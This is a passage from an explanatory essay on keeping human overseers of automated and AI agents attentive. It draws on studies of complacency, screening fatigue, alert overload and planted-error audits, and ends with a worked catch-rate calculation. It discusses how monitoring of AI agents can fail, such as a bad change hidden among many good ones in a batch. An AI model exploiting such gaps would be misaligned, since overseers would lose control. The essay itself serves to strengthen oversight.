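Using fake items takes a moderate amount of work. If 2% of items are fakes, reviewers spend roughly 2% of their time on them, and someone has to invent the fakes and withdraw every one that a reviewer approves. The method fails when the fakes are easier or harder to spot than real errors. The trade supplement Aquatics Guide (2019) describes pools that test their lifeguards with manikins in still water, without the turbulence and obstructions of a busy day. The lifeguards do well on these tests, so the pools assign them zones that are too large.

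### Giving the task back for a while

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested another remedy in the flight simulator from the complacency experiments. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at catching the automation's failures. Some participants then had to watch the gauges by themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again. Afterwards they caught significantly more of its failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated throughout. Returning the task to everyone at a fixed time worked about as well as returning it only to those who had been monitoring badly.

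This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because the participants kept their other tasks throughout. They worked without the automation for ten of the 90 minutes. The benefit lasted through the remaining 40 minutes, but the experiment could not show whether it would last a week. The method also works poorly where the machine does far more than the person could. A developer can write one function by hand, but would learn little about what five agents were doing by taking over from them for ten minutes. A return to manual control during a busy period also adds work when the overseer has least time for it.

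### Watching the overseer

In a study by Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski (2011), two American trucking companies installed cameras that recorded drivers during sudden manoeuvres, and managers used the video to coach them. Risky events per mile fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other. The study does not show what the cameras would do without coaching. After the Tempe crash, Uber also added a camera system and put a second person in each car.

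Office work has fewer sudden manoeuvres to record than driving. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether people stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also caution that this tracking is workplace surveillance and that a manager can later use the data to judge performance. People also adapt to whatever is measured, as Tesla drivers did by nudging the wheel. A reviewer who knows that the software times reviews can open a request and read email until enough time has passed.

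Rutten and colleagues doubted that eye trackers would work reliably in the cockpit in all lighting or when pilots wore sunglasses, and they expected pilots to reject anything more intrusive.

### Shorter watches and fewer items

EU rules normally allow airport screeners to watch an uninterrupted flow of X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes, after which they must do something else for at least ten. Screeners can do other work in those ten minutes, so the rule costs the employer less than a third of their wages.

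The benefit of such limits is less clear. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with 1.2 million women in the English breast screening programme, where two people read every mammogram. In half the batches, the second reader went through the scans in the opposite order, so that the two readers would not be tired when they reached the same scans. This made no difference to how many cancers they found, and detection did not decline as readers worked through a batch. The batches were fairly short, so the result does not justify ten-hour shifts. But it suggests that experts making active judgements stay accurate for longer than Mackworth's radar watchers, and that time limits matter more for monitoring than for review.

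American law also limits how many slides a technician who examines cervical smears may read: at most 100 a day, spread over at least eight hours, or one every 4.8 minutes. When computers began to pick out the suspicious areas first, an American Society of Cytopathology task force responded to the automation by recommending a lower number, an average of fewer than 70 a day for slides prepared this way. An employer would have been inclined to raise the number, because technicians could now work faster.

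In the earlier queueing example, a reviewer with 19 three-minute requests an hour kept people waiting 57 minutes. A cap of 12 an hour would cut the wait to four and a half minutes, but somebody else would have to review the other seven. A cap fails if reviewers rush through their quota and then get on with their own work, because it limits how many items they approve but doesn't make them review each one carefully.

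### Fewer approvals and automated first checks

Hospital software warns doctors when two drugs may interact, and doctors ignore most of the warnings. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same warnings. One sorted them by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones. Its doctors acted on 29% of the moderately serious warnings, compared with 10% at the other hospital. They acted on all of the most serious ones because the software required them to. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is at most suggestive evidence that sorting the warnings made doctors heed more of them.

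An AI agent could stop asking about harmless steps, or finish a logical unit of work and present it for one review, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. An overseer with other work would then switch between jobs less often. But someone must decide which steps to leave unreviewed. A batch can hide one bad change among forty good ones, and the review may come too late, such as after the agent has deleted a database. Batching is therefore safest for work that the reviewer can undo.

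Automated checks can go first and leave the doubtful cases to people. The check in Anthropic's trial blocked 89% of the dangerous commands without requiring the testers' attention, but such checks also block some harmless commands by mistake. If people still see every command that passes the check, dangerous ones become about nine times rarer among them, and Wolfe's results suggest that people would then miss a larger share. It is better to show people only the commands the check is unsure about, where errors are more common. Because this arrangement fails when the check is confidently wrong, people should also review a few of its confident decisions, chosen at random.

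### Redesigning the overseer's post

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the attention and skill that oversight needs. They think no single remedy is enough, and they want employers to change the overseer's job as well as the software. Under their proposals, the person who approves an agent's work would not benefit from its approval, and employers would drop targets that reward volume. Overseers would regularly do the underlying task without AI, and for important decisions they would record their own view before seeing the agent's.

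Separating the roles would remove the conflict of interest that arises when developers approve their own agents' commands, but the new reviewer would know less about the project and would cost another wage. In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate how much any of these changes would raise the catch rate. They acknowledge one obstacle, which is that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

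They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to have authorised. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, since the developers who learned to divide their agents' work into small, testable pieces had adapted sensibly.

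*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, the 2025 work-design study, started from how the job feels to the people doing it. Twelve people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which is in effect what Relins and Birks say real oversight requires, but they did not have time to finish. Many found the work frustrating or pointless.

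The participants then designed a better screen. Some left out the "accept" button for individual answers because it led them to judge every one. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Others sorted the answers by the AI's confidence, or put students just below the pass mark first, since a mistake in their grades would matter most.

The study suggests combining oversight with other tasks when it is dull whatever the screen looks like. It did not test this or measure how many wrong marks people caught. Its participants suggested writing helpful comments to the students, which is productive work that nobody can do properly without reading the answer the AI has marked. It is hard to think of an equivalent task for the attendant with the robots and the emails.

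### A worked audit

An employer can plant errors to estimate how often its overseers catch them. Suppose a company plants 40 in a month of ordinary work, and its overseers, who all have other duties, catch 14. The catch rate is 35%, but because the sample is small, the usual 95% interval runs from about 22% to 50%.

The manager can reject any claim that the overseers catch most errors. If they caught 80%, they would almost never catch as few as 14 of the planted errors. The manager can also estimate how many real errors got through. If the overseers caught 7 real errors that month, and they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, there were about 20 and they missed about 13. Across the whole interval for the catch rate, the number missed ranges from 7 to 25, and chance variation in the 7 widens that range further. Both conclusions depend on the planted errors being about as hard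 to spot as the real ones.

Interpreting the 35% also requires the false alarm rate. If the overseers rejected 5% of the sound items, their d′ is about 1.3, so they can tell errors from sound work, though not well.

The result also doesn't show that side work is to blame. To test that, the company would have to remove the side work and repeat the audit. If the overseers then caught 20 of 40 planted errors, the rise from 35% to 50% would not be clear evidence of improvement, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 36. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points, the company would need about 170 planted errors with side work and 170 without, which would take more than four months each at the same pace. It should alternate the two arrangements weekly, in case the AI or the work changes during the test.

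The manager should be especially careful about judging individuals. If ten equally good overseers each saw four of the planted errors, about two would still catch none by bad luck.

Even so, a rough catch rate may be enough to decide. In the break-even example, a dedicated overseer caught 80% of failures, side work earned 25 dollars an hour, and failures would have cost the firm 50 dollars an hour with nobody watching. If the loaded overseers' true rate is between 22% and 50%, the side work costs the firm between 15 and 29 dollars an hour in extra failures, so the manager cannot tell whether it pays. Counting outsiders' losses raises the cost to between 30 and 58 dollars an hour, which is more than the side work earns.
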